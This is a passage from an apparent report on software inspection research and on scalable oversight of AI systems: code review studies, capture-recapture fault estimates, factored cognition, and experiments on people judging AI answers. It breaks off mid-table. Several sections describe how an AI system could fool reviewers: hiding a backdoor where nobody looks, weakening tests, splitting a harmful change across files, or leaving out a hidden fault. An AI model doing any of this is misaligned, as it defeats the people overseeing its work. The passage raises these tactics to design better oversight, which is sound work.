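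Inspections take a lot of staff time. Fagan put it at 90 to 100 person-hours for systems software, apparently for about a thousand lines, judging by the hourly inspection rates in the same article. They also delay projects, since several busy people have to find a time to meet. Porter, Siy and Votta (1995), in *A Review of Software Inspections*, estimated that inspections had lengthened the work on one release of AT&T's telephone-switching software from 60 weeks to 70.

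### Whether the meeting finds anything new

Fagan thought that teams found most faults during the inspection meeting. In 1993, Lawrence Votta of AT&T checked this by recording when reviewers had first noticed each fault in a set of design inspections. (Later papers he co-wrote give the number of inspections as 13, 20 or 50.) Only about 5% of the faults first came up at the meeting. Votta suggested replacing the meeting with "depositions", in which the author sees each reviewer separately to collect the faults they found.

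A later study of code inspections at the same company seemed to contradict this, because about 30% of the faults first came up at the meeting. McCarthy, Porter and colleagues looked for an explanation in *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives* and learned that some developers searched for faults while preparing, while others only familiarized themselves with the code and left the searching for the meeting. Developers who wait will find more faults at the meeting, even if the team finds no more in total.

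McCarthy and colleagues also reread their notes on the code inspections. In the 40% of inspections where the notes were good enough, only 30% of the faults first found at the meeting came from a visible discussion. The reviewers may have found many of the others just because they were reading the code a second time.

To test this, the researchers gave teams of three a requirements document, which describes what a program should do, and two sessions of up to two and a half hours. The teams used one of three methods:

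- Members read the document alone without noting any faults, then met to find them.
- Members searched for faults alone, then met to go through them and look for more.
- Members searched alone twice and never met.

*A Family of Empirical Studies* (2010) reports a first run with 21 graduate students and a later one with 27 professional developers. The teams that never met found the most faults. After the first session they were level with the teams that had also searched alone but would meet in the second, so their advantage came from searching again instead of meeting. Teams that met found five of 42 faults more often than teams that didn't, but the difference was statistically significant for only one of the five.

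Johnson and Tjahjono (1998), in *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?*, ran a separate experiment with 24 groups of three. Reviews with a meeting took significantly more effort and did not find significantly more faults, but participants preferred them. *Assessing Software Review Meetings* reanalyzed this experiment and one from Maryland, and found many striking similarities between their results.

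These results fit the research on brainstorming, where people also produce more when they work separately. Reviewers with two sessions will probably find more faults if they search alone in both.

### Discarding false alarms

Meetings are better at removing false alarms. In Johnson and Tjahjono's experiment, the groups that met reported significantly fewer. In the Maryland experiment, the teams that never met reported the most.

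False alarms take up a large part of an inspector's work. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, followed 88 inspections of a compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run) at Lucent, formerly part of AT&T. They sorted every issue by what the author later did about it:

| | Issues reviewers noted alone | Issues recorded at the meeting |
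|---|---|---|
| False alarms (author changed nothing) | about half | 22% |
| Matters of style or readability | 35 to 40% | 60% |
| True faults | 13% | 18% |

The second column also includes issues first raised at the meeting, so the two columns do not describe the same list. Still, teams dropped about 26% of the issues reviewers brought to meetings, and the share of false alarms fell by more than half.

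Some of the dropped issues may have been real faults. In an experiment with more than 100 undergraduates, teams that met lost more true faults than they gained, and most of those lost were ones that only one member had found. This fits the "truth supported wins" rule, where a correct answer needs a second supporter. The next team may also miss a fault that only one reviewer noticed.

Whether a meeting is worth holding depends on how much time a false alarm takes up. Suppose four reviewers hand in 100 issues, and each issue takes the author 15 minutes to check. If the reviewers and the author meet for two hours and discard 26 issues as false alarms, the meeting uses ten person-hours and saves the author six and a half. The meeting loses time unless it also finds a few new faults, or unless a false alarm wastes much more than 15 minutes, for example by leading someone to "fix" correct code.

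If an AI system wrote the code, it could check all 100 issues in minutes, but it would then be deciding which objections to its own work were valid. The Lucent researchers let authors decide this because authors understood their code best and had no obvious reason to mislead anyone. An oversight panel would need someone other than the AI system to check the issues it dismissed.

### How many inspectors to use

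Porter and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how many reviewers an inspection needs. For 18 months, each time a piece of code was ready, they chose at random whether one, two or four people would review it and drew the reviewers from a pool of 11 experienced developers. Some pieces went to two separate teams, and for some of these the code's author had to fix the faults the first team had found before the second team started.

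Two reviewers found as many faults as four, and one reviewer found fewer. Splitting four people into two pairs did not help. Larger teams took more hours. Across all inspections, the median was 22 person-hours and 12 true faults per thousand lines.

Four reviewers did no better than two, which is surprising because members of the same team rarely found the same faults. The median overlap between members' findings was zero in both two-person and four-person teams, and individual members of large teams found as much as members of small ones, so two extra people should have added many new faults. Porter and colleagues suspect that larger teams discarded more real faults at the meeting, since they dropped a larger share of the issues. But only 13 inspections used a single team of four, and some pieces of code contain far more faults than others, so the experiment could have missed a moderate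 advantage for larger teams.

Who reviewed the code mattered more than how the researchers organized the reviewers. In the researchers' model of how many faults were found, the number of reviewers and teams explained about 2% of the variation. The code's size, its function and the presence of two particular reviewers together explained about 50%. *A Family of Empirical Studies* concludes that reviewers' expertise is the best explanation so far of how well an inspection works.

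### Inspections with meeting software

Group support systems improve lists more reliably than decisions, and most of the work in an inspection meeting is making a list.

In *Supporting Inspections with an Electronic Meeting System*, Van Genuchten, Cornelissen and Van Dijk (1997) studied 14 inspections at Philips Medical Systems and the software company Baan. The electronic meetings contributed much more to the overall result than traditional ones did. In *Using group support systems for software inspections*, Van Genuchten (2001) compared 87 inspections at Baan that used meeting software with 102 that did not. Once teams were used to the software, inspections with it were up to 40% more effective and efficient. These inspections were routine work and were not randomized, so the projects or the people may also have differed.

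*Improving Software Inspections with Group Process Support* describes a controlled comparison of 30 student groups. Ten groups just talked, ten talked and wrote their findings on large sheets of paper, and ten used the software. The groups with the software found the most faults, and one or two members were less likely to dominate them. Paper and software both kept groups from getting sidetracked.

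But people who used the software felt more overloaded than those who talked, and thought their group more often failed to take in what members contributed. They also accepted the group's findings less readily, perhaps because they seldom asked one another to explain a fault. This reluctance is a serious weakness if a panel has to convince a company to delay a release.

Software can also help teams sort the list. In an experiment with 37 participants, Grünbacher, Halling and Biffl found that their tools reduced meeting effort and helped inspectors identify false alarms and lose fewer true faults (*An Empirical Study on Groupware Support for Software Inspection Meetings*).

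These comparisons show that software improves an inspection meeting. But none of them included reviewers who searched separately for the same total time, so they don't show whether the improved meeting is better than no meeting.

### Estimating what the reviewers missed

After an inspection, someone has to decide whether the program is good enough to release. That depends on how many faults remain, which nobody knows. Inspectors can estimate the number with *capture-recapture*, a method biologists developed for counting animals. Biologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then count how many fish in the next catch have marks.

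Suppose reviewer A finds 20 faults and reviewer B finds 15, and ten of these are the same. A found ten of B's 15 faults, or two thirds. If A also found two thirds of all the faults in the program, the 20 that A found are two thirds of the total:

estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the two reviewers have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different faults, so about five remain.

This calculation assumes that the reviewers search independently and that B's faults are a fair sample of all the faults. The estimate can be far off if either assumption fails:

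| What the program contains | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 faults, all equally easy to find | 20 | 15 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| The same 30, and 30 that neither reviewer can see | 20 | 15 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| 20 easy faults and 20 hard ones | 20 | 20 | 14 | 29 | 40 |
| 45 faults, with reviewers who look for different kinds | 20 | 15 | 2 | 150 | 45 |

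In the second row, the reviewers share a blind spot of 30 faults, so they would report that five faults remain when 35 do. In the third row, each reviewer catches 80% of the easy faults and 20% of the hard ones. Both catch most of the easy faults, which makes their lists look more complete than they are. They would expect about three more faults when about 14 remain.

In the last row, by contrast, the estimate is much too high because reviewers with different specialties find few faults in common. Porter and colleagues tried capture-recapture at Lucent and gave it up because inspectors often found completely different sets of faults. When the lists are short, a single shared fault can also change the estimate drastically. Two reviewers who find three faults each and have one in common give an estimate of nine, but with none in common the formula divides by zero.

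Planted faults also make it possible to estimate how many other faults reviewers missed. Porter, Siy and Votta describe an experiment by Knight and Myers in which 14 graduate students inspected a C program of more than 4,000 lines that contained 45 planted faults. The students found 30 of these, or two thirds, and raised about 26 other issues that seemed to affect how the program ran. If the program's own faults were as easy to find as the planted ones, there were about 39 of them, and the students missed about 13.

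The most accurate method is to wait and count the faults that turn up in use, as Fagan did at Aetna, but the count comes too late to help decide whether to release.

All these methods are unreliable against someone who places a fault deliberately. A programmer or AI system with information about where reviewers usually look can put the fault somewhere else. Suppose a program has 30 ordinary faults and one hidden way in for an attacker. The reviewers find 25 faults, estimate that five remain, and inspect the program again until their lists agree and the estimate falls to zero. The program now has fewer ordinary faults, but the attacker's way in is still there, and the reviewers have a reason to stop searching because their estimate is zero.

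### How auditors look for fraud

Auditors have to plan for this kind of concealment. In 2002, the US auditing standard SAS No. 99 began to require the team on every audit to discuss how managers might commit fraud and hide it. Teams hold these sessions before most of the checking to decide where to look.

Tina Carpenter tested fraud brainstorming sessions in a 2007 experiment with teams of practicing auditors. The auditors first wrote down ways in which fraud might have occurred, then met as a team. Meeting reduced the total number of ideas, as in other brainstorming experiments. But the teams had more good ideas than individual auditors had written down beforehand, and some of the good ideas were new. These new ideas are better evidence that meeting helps than the comparison with individual auditors, although auditors might also have had some new ideas if they had spent the same time thinking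 alone.

The auditors' estimates of the risk of fraud also rose after the meeting, particularly when the case did involve fraud. This is encouraging, because becoming equally suspicious of everyone would only produce more false alarms.

In 2009, Antoinette Lynch, Uday Murthy and Terry Engle compared teams that brainstormed about fraud risks face to face with teams that did so through software. The teams that used software identified more of the relevant risks.

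Both experiments measured ideas and risk estimates rather than frauds caught. An audit team can list the right scheme and still fail to find it in the accounts, especially if the managers have forged the documents that would reveal it.

A panel that reviews an AI agent's work could hold the same kind of session before opening the code. Each member would write down ways the agent could hide a fault. The agent might weaken a test so that faulty code passes, or spread a harmful change over several files so that each part looks harmless. The panel would then assign someone to check each possibility.

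Experiments on inspection methods support giving reviewers specific things to look for. *A Family of Empirical Studies* reports tests in which 48 graduate students and 21 professional developers inspected requirements documents. Some searched freely, some used a general checklist, and some followed a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault, such as missing functions. The checklist was no better than searching freely, but reviewers with a procedure found more of the faults it targeted and just as many of the others. However, the faults in these documents were honest mistakes, and a procedure can target a deliberate trick only if someone on the panel has thought of it.

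### Reviewing code that an AI system wrote

Programmers who use AI tools spend part of their time reviewing code that nobody on their team wrote. In the first half of 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each of 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and three quarters of them said they read every line it wrote.

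In a trial of early-2025 AI tools, developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI, yet they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Part of the extra work was checking and correcting the AI's code. The slowdown may no longer apply, because the tools of late 2026 are much stronger. The trial also didn't measure how many faults the developers missed. But their misjudgment of their own speed is a reason not to rely on reviewers' impressions of how well a review went.

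The amount of code is a harder problem. If an AI agent changes 20,000 lines overnight, inspecting them at the Lucent teams' median of 22 person-hours per thousand lines would take 440 person-hours, or 11 weeks of work for one person. At Fagan's rate it would take more than four times as long. Fagan warned that other work tends to push inspections aside even when people write all the code.

Teams can save some of this time by leaving style to automated tools, since style issues made up 60% of those recorded at Lucent's meetings. To find other faults, they will probably have to choose which parts of the work to inspect. An agent that can predict this choice can put a fault in a part that nobody will read, so the team should randomly select at least some of the parts it inspects.

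Reviewers also need to understand code that no colleague can explain to them. Porter, Siy and Votta describe a study by Rifkin and Deimel of three software groups of 30 to 35 professionals, all of whom already knew how to run inspections. One group received a day and a half of training in reading and understanding programs. The number of faults its customers reported then fell by 90%, while the number for the other two groups did not change. Only one group was trained, so something else may have caused the drop, but the result fits the other evidence that an inspection depends mostly on what individual reviewers can see.

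Fagan usually chose the coder as reader, but this does not suit AI-written code. An AI system can paraphrase its own program fluently, but it may describe what the code should do rather than what it does, and it could leave out a fault it had hidden. At Lucent, a reviewer rather than the author paraphrased the code. A panel can do the same, then ask the AI system for its explanation and recheck the code wherever the two accounts differ.

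## Dividing a task that no single reviewer can grasp

If one person would need 11 weeks to inspect an AI agent's overnight changes, a company could give 11 people a week's work each. Dividing the work this way deals with the amount of code. Some alignment researchers hope it can also deal with the difficulty, so that reviewers who each understand only a small part can together judge something none of them could follow as a whole.

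### Amplification and factored cognition

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed training AI systems on this principle. Their method, *iterated amplification*, is meant for questions whose answers people cannot grade. It repeats a cycle:

1. A person receives a hard question, such as which of two designs for a public transit system is better, and breaks it into easier ones about costs, risks and passengers' needs.
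2. Copies of the AI system answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines these answers into an answer to the hard question.
4. The AI system learns to give that answer directly, and the person starts again with the improved system.

At first the system answers at random, so it learns only what the person can answer without help. Once it can handle simple questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and it then learns to answer those too. If all goes well, the final system approximates an enormous team of copies of the person. The person only decides how to split questions and combine answers, so nobody has to grade a hard answer.

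Ought, a nonprofit research organization, studied the same idea under the name *factored cognition*, which means solving hard problems by combining small contributions from people who don't see the whole problem. Ought's *Factored Cognition* illustrates it with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question but can delegate tasks to 100 assistants, each as capable as you and with 15 minutes of their own. If each assistant also has 100 assistants, 10,101 people put about 2,500 hours into the question, and nobody works on it for more than 15 minutes.

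All of this assumes that the question splits into parts that someone can judge without seeing the rest. Christiano and colleagues did not test that assumption. They used five computational puzzles, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points, and wrote a program to split them. The AI system learned the puzzles almost as fast as one trained on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while the other system needed tens of millions of correct answers. But the researchers acknowledged that the experiments did not show whether people can split interesting real tasks.

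### Errors between the parts

Suppose an AI system argues that a hospital can get through an eight-hour power cut, and four reviewers each check one step:

1. With only essential equipment running, the hospital needs 400 kilowatts.
2. The generator can supply 500 kilowatts.
3. A full tank of fuel keeps the generator running for ten hours.
4. The generator therefore supplies enough power for long enough.

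The first reviewer adds up the equipment's power needs and gets 400 kilowatts. The second finds a figure of 500 kilowatts in the generator's manual. The third finds a test record in which a full tank lasted ten hours. The fourth sees only the others' conclusions and confirms that 500 is more than 400 and ten is more than eight, and all four approve.

But the generator was supplying only 300 kilowatts during the test. If fuel use rises in proportion to the load, a full tank lasts seven and a half hours at 400 kilowatts, and the power fails half an hour early. Ten reviewers per step would have approved the argument too, because the error is a mismatch between steps 1 and 3. As in a hidden profile, different people hold the facts that would expose the error, and they never combine them.

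The organizer could require every step to include its conditions. If step 3 read "ten hours at 300 kilowatts", the fourth reviewer could catch the error. But whoever writes the steps has to realize that the load matters, and an AI system trying to hide the problem could leave the load out.

Alternatively, reviewers could check the steps against one another. A 100-step argument has 4,950 pairs of steps. Some errors appear only when someone compares three steps together, and there are 161,700 possible sets of three.

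The same arithmetic applies to large teams. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, pointed out that n people who must all coordinate with one another form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 100 form 4,950. Newcomers also need training from people who are already busy, so Brooks concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

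Factored cognition avoids most of this overhead because people communicate only with whoever gave them a question and whomever they ask for help. The 10,101 people in Ought's thought experiment need 10,100 connections instead of about 51 million. But the reviewer of step 3 then misses the conversation in which a colleague would ask, "At what load?"

Splitting a task works well when its parts hardly affect one another. In *Break It Down*, Cheng, Teevan and colleagues had people do arithmetic, sorting and transcription either as large tasks or as many small ones. The small tasks took longer in total but produced better work.

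### How small mistakes add up

Even if no errors lie between the steps, a long argument gives reviewers many chances to make a mistake. If each of n steps has its own checker, who judges it correctly with probability p, and the checkers' mistakes are independent, the chance that nobody makes a mistake is

pⁿ

If an argument has 100 steps and checkers are right 99% of the time, the chance that they judge every step correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Checkers who are right 99.9% of the time raise that chance to 90%. For an argument of 1,000 steps, they would have to be right 99.99% of the time to reach the same 90%.

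Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of this effect. Accuracy fell slightly with each additional level of splitting, because a correct answer at one level required several correct answers at the level below.

The 37% does not mean that the panel misses most flaws. If the panel accepts an argument only when every step passes, it will reject nearly every argument with a false step, but also 63% of sound arguments, because one false alarm is enough. Additional checkers can fix this, at very different costs:

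| Who checks each of 100 steps | Checks for a sound argument | Sound arguments accepted | Arguments with one false step rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 100 | 37% | 99.6% |
| Three people, majority decides | 300 | 97% | over 99.9% |
| Two people, and a third if they disagree | 202 | 97% | over 99.9% |
| One person, and two more if the first objects, majority decides | 102 | 98% | 99.0% |

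Rechecking only the objections takes very little work because there are few of them, but it doesn't catch flaws that the first checker misses. An organizer who worries more about missed flaws than false alarms should therefore have two people check each step.

These figures assume that checkers make mistakes independently. If half of each checker's mistakes are instead shared by all the checkers, three checkers per step judge all 100 steps correctly only about 60% of the time, and adding more checkers cannot raise that above 61%.

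### Ought's experiments with people

Ought (2018) built two web apps to try factored cognition with human participants. Mosaic let people split a question into smaller questions for others to answer. In Relay, programmers took turns at mathematical puzzles from Project Euler, a website that can check answers automatically. Each player had ten minutes to read what earlier players had left, add notes or code, and hand over to someone who had not seen the puzzle.

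From September to November 2018, 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, while one of them working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. But the time was unevenly spread, and 15 puzzles had five players or fewer. Ought did not have a comparison group solve the same puzzles alone, so nobody knows how much less efficient the relay was.

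The players' failures are more informative than the score. Some players opened a ten-page document and spent their whole turn reading it. One puzzle went through 41 players, and one wrong line of code was still there at the end, because finding it required more understanding of the problem than anyone could gain in ten minutes. Players made the most progress when someone had left them a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

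Relay tested handing over work more than splitting it. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) came closer to the original idea. One person read a Roger Ebert film review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The same person then argued for the claim, using subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second person who had read the review added quotations that undermined the argument.

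The judges had not read the review. Each saw one step, either the claim with its subclaims or a subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely that claim or subclaim was to be true. At least four judges rated each step, and the group accepted a claim only if every step passed. For comparison, other judges saw just the claim, or the claim with a few quotations and no subclaims.

| What judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Overall accuracy |
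|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 2 of 25 | 26 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 24 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of the full argument | 10 of 24 | 24 of 25 | 69% |

People who saw only fragments could therefore recognize some bad arguments, but the evidence is weak. The judges disagreed so much that the results depended on how Ought combined their ratings, and Ought chose the settings in the table after seeing the data. With two other settings, accuracy for the full arguments was 59% and 55%. The difference between 65% and 69% is too small to show that splitting an argument further helped. Ought's employees also wrote the claims and arguments, and chose claims that suited the method.

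When false claims got through, the cause was usually missing evidence. One false claim was that Ebert was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims established that Ebert had discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. In fact he was excited about its artistic treatment of history. None of the subclaims connected his excitement to the politics, and the judges did not notice the gap. The person arguing against the claim could not point it out, because the rules allowed only quotations, and a quotation cannot show that evidence is missing.

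This is the generator problem in an argument with only a few steps. Ought suggested letting critics write objections in their own words. It also expected larger arguments with simpler steps to work better, but had not tested either idea.

Ought then moved from splitting work among people to splitting it among language models. In April 2022, *Ought's theory of change* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022) described the organization as an applied machine learning lab. Its main project by then was Elicit, an AI research assistant. That September, Ought released a programming library and a tutorial for building programs out of many small calls to a language model.

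### Specialists who can only rule things out

A cardiologist who doesn't know what is wrong with a patient may still be certain that it isn't the heart. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, showed how to use such judgments to measure an AI system's accuracy when nobody knows the right answers. Every specialist looks at the whole case but judges only whether the problem lies in their own field.

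The AI system answers multiple-choice questions with K options, each from a different specialist's field. For each question, the organizer picks one of the K specialists at random and asks whether the correct answer lies in their field. A "yes" gives the organizer the correct answer, while a "no" rules out one option and so provides what statisticians call a *complementary label*. The organizer then calculates q, the share of questions with a "no" in which the AI system avoided the ruled-out option.

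Avoiding one wrong option is not the same as being right, so q is higher than the system's accuracy, A. If the system is right, it always avoids the ruled-out option. If it is wrong, it has chosen one of K − 1 wrong options, and since the organizer picked the specialist at random, the chance that this is the one the specialist ruled out is 1/(K − 1). The share of questions on which the system chose a ruled-out option is therefore

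1 − q = (1 − A)/(K − 1)

Solving for A gives

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

Suppose specialists from four fields rule out one diagnosis in each of 300 cases, and the AI system chose the ruled-out diagnosis in 20 of them. Then q is 280/300, or about 93%, and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.933 − 2, or 80%. The estimate is *unbiased*, which means it would be right on average if the organizer repeated the procedure many times.

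A single estimate is less precise than one from the same number of correct answers, because each "no" carries less information. To match the precision of n correct answers, the organizer needs

n × [1 + (K − 2)/A]

complementary labels. With four options and 80% accuracy, that is 3.5 times as many. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, it is 71 times as many. Since some specialists will say yes, Yin and colleagues also combine the two kinds of label and give more weight to the more precise estimate.

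They tested the formula on exams with known answers, using small OpenAI models. On a medical exam with four options per question, the accuracy estimate from 300 complementary labels averaged 92.7% over three runs, the same as the figure from the complete answer key. On a general exam with ten options, the estimates averaged 77%, close to the true 78%, but their standard deviation between runs was 12 percentage points. The method did worst on Japanese financial reports, where the model had to choose among 16 industries. Complementary labels alone gave accuracy estimates of 11% on a small set of reports and 27% on a larger one, compared with 19% and 22% using correct answers.

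Yin and colleagues also used the labels to guide an automatic search for better ways to prompt and combine models. The arrangements it found beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks, although the search itself may account for much of the advantage.

No specialists took part in these experiments. The researchers produced all the labels from the answer keys, so the experiments confirmed the mathematics but did not test whether real experts can rule out options reliably, as the formula requires. Suppose the AI system in the four-diagnosis example is right 80% of the time, but its wrong diagnoses are so plausible that the relevant specialist accepts half of them. The system then seems to choose ruled-out options less often than it really does, and the formula gives an accuracy of about 90%.

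The formula also assumes that exactly one option is correct and that this option belongs to exactly one field. Yin and colleagues suggest using the method to find software faults by asking the engineers responsible for each component whether the fault is in theirs. If the fault comes from the way two components interact, every engineer can truthfully say no. Finally, the method estimates how often a system is wrong but does not identify the wrong answers. It could help a hospital decide whether to buy a diagnostic system, but it would not protect a particular patient.

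### Whether hard judgments split

Christiano and colleagues gave several reasons to expect that splitting would work on hard real tasks. Splitting can be inefficient and still help, because if ten copies of an AI system working together do even 10% better than one, the system has something better to learn from. The copies can also work one after another, so the task doesn't have to be one that can be done in parallel. Human organizations often outperform individuals despite office politics, and the copies should have no such politics because their training rewards only solving the problem in front of them.

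Sceptics reply that people who work on hard problems together spend much of their time explaining things to one another. In a team that designs a device with a laser, the best solution to a problem with the laser may be to change the software, which only someone who understands both will see. If 100 people with a tenth of the time each replaced a team of ten, there might be nobody who understood enough to notice this solution. Some problems also depend on concepts that take weeks to learn. Ought's researchers thought a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook would be especially hard to split, because a reader who has worked through the earlier chapters has built up an intuition that people with 15 minutes each would lack. If a method is supposed to work on hard problems in general, a single part that can't be split can ruin the answer.

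Much of this disagreement is about why large organizations work badly. Copies of one well-trained system would avoid the problem if the main cause is that members want different things, but not if it is that information gets lost between people, since the copies would lose it too. The Relay players had no competing interests and still solved few puzzles, which favors the second explanation, though they were beginners at an unusual task with very short turns.

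Splitting a task may also help when some parts remain hard, as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers how people might assess whether an advanced AI system is safe. Some parts will remain matters of judgment on which experts disagree, such as how much a particular experiment reveals about whether the system is scheming. Combining the parts is harder because their uncertainties can be related, for instance if several experiments used the same unrepresentative test model.

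Another option is to send people only the parts that the AI system finds difficult. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes this kind of delegation, in which models handle the parts they are confident about. It also warns that parts can lose the context they need. In the generator example, the AI system could have been confident about all four steps, although its confidence would have been justified only for the first three, and a human reviewer might never have seen the argument.

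As of October 2026, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still listed as an open question which tasks can be usefully divided. An organizer who cannot tell in advance whether a task will divide usefully should have at least one person read the whole argument, even if that person cannot check every step. A reader who saw both the hospital's 400 kilowatts and the record of the fuel test could have asked about the load.

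## Experiments on people and groups judging AI

Someone who reads an AI system's whole argument may catch an error in how its steps connect, or may find the argument convincing and miss the error. To find out which is more likely, researchers show people an AI system's answers, warn them that some are wrong, and compare the people's accuracy with the system's. People who accepted every answer would match the system's accuracy, so reviewers have to beat it to show that their judgment helps.

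### Twenty minutes of research

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 hard questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the freelancers worked through it as follows:

1. They estimated how likely each answer was to be right.
2. They read an answer from GPT-4, with its reasoning. They knew that the system was right most of the time but not always.
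3. They revised their estimate.
4. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI tools, and gave a final estimate.

Half of them also received a list of questions, written by the same model, that they could look up to check its answer. Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI output.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| AI alone (deference) | 75% |
| People who saw the AI's answer | 74% |
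| People who saw the answer and the list of questions | 73% |
| People who saw neither | 73% |

Doing research made the freelancers more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Paying some of them $15 for each correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues blame *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and people may have trusted the conclusion more each time they confirmed one of them.

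Two of the ten people who worked without AI got 90% and 88% right, more than any of the 106 who saw its answers. Two others got 50% and 58%. The standard deviation of scores was 12 percentage points among the ten, compared with 4 to 6 points among people who saw the AI's answers. Heavy reliance on the AI would narrow the spread, because people who accepted every answer would all get the same score. Ten people are too few to establish that this happened, and the researchers did not assign them at random. But if seeing an AI's answer makes reviewers' judgments more alike, a panel that has seen it loses much of the benefit of having several members.

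In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, an older model that was right on three of them. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. They found the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had been wrong. But their overall accuracy implies that they also gave wrong answers to about 18% of the questions the model had got right. Out of 100 questions, they corrected about nine of the model's errors and introduced about 13 new ones.

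In 20 of the 72 successes, the model gave the correct answer itself during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a system that deceives competently or is consistently wrong.

Half of the 192 people first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. This half did better than the rest when the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned this comparison, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly. In the version they published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues caution that their results apply only to the simple methods they tested and reveal little about scalable oversight in general. Experts judged that only about 40% of the model's research questions would help a layperson, so better questions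 might have worked.

### When people know something the system doesn't

Earlier results had been more encouraging. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations and found that, on factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for people who answered incorrectly. In a replication with a stronger model, the gap was larger, at 3.6 messages compared with 5.8.

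This suggests that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred when they didn't. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30 questions out of 100, and the model gets 70% of any set of questions right. If they answer those 30 and defer on the rest, they get 30 + 49 = 79 right without judging the model's reasoning. This gain over the model's 70 disappears if the model also gets those 30 right. The conversations do not prove that people used this strategy, because harder questions might also take more messages. On a reading task with long stories, the number of messages made no difference.

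Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024 when they combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. As Recchia and colleagues summarize it, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination usually beat both when the people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI when the AI was better. The average loss did not appear in the experiments from 2022 and 2023 taken separately.

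AI advice does not always help people, even when they make better decisions than the AI. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) describes a randomized trial in which risk scores did not make a judge's bail decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with the scores or with a language model would have made the decisions worse.

### Sending people the uncertain cases

An AI system that is better than people overall may still be worse on some questions, and an organizer who can identify those questions can send them to people. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They ran an AI fact-checker up to 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. They took its most common verdict on each sentence as its answer, and the share of runs that gave that verdict as its confidence.

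The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. People working alone averaged 75.1%, and a majority vote of five or six people per sentence reached 80.6%. If five people who are each right 75% of the time made independent mistakes and every sentence were equally hard, their vote would be right about 90% of the time. The actual vote improved on individual accuracy by only about a third as much, which suggests that people shared many of their mistakes.

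Deferring to the AI was therefore more accurate overall than using the vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the vote for those 280 and the AI for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy.

Jain and colleagues then tested ways of helping people with the uncertain sentences. Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. When people saw only the search results and quotations the AI had found, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly and did not fall on the others. When several people saw this evidence and voted, the combined system's accuracy reached 91.3%.

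In a later round, showing evidence no longer helped. People from the same pool had become better at the task by then and averaged 82.7% on their own over the whole set. Seeing the AI's full output with its confidence made them worse. A panel would have to keep testing whether its tools still help.

An overseer should expect somewhat worse results than the study reported, for two reasons. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on the same sentences they used to report the result. Careful human raters had also supplied the correct answers, so people could check these sentences, given enough skill and time.

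Routing also depends on an AI system being less confident when it is wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents that audited patients' medical records. Two of them had almost equal accuracy, 72.8% and 72.5%, but reaching 76% reliability under the same kind of review policy required human review of 39.2% of the first agent's cases and 29.6% of the second's. An organizer who looked only at accuracy would have missed this difference.

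### Committees of three

Two studies from 2026 tested human votes on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* used questions on science, long texts, facts and deception, with GPT-5-mini as the AI. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* used 3,957 items closer to real oversight, such as spotting unsafe plans by AI agents, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet as the main comparison. In both, people answered separately, and the researchers took the most common answer.

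| | One person | Vote | AI alone (deference) | Routing between vote and AI | Perfect choice between vote and AI |
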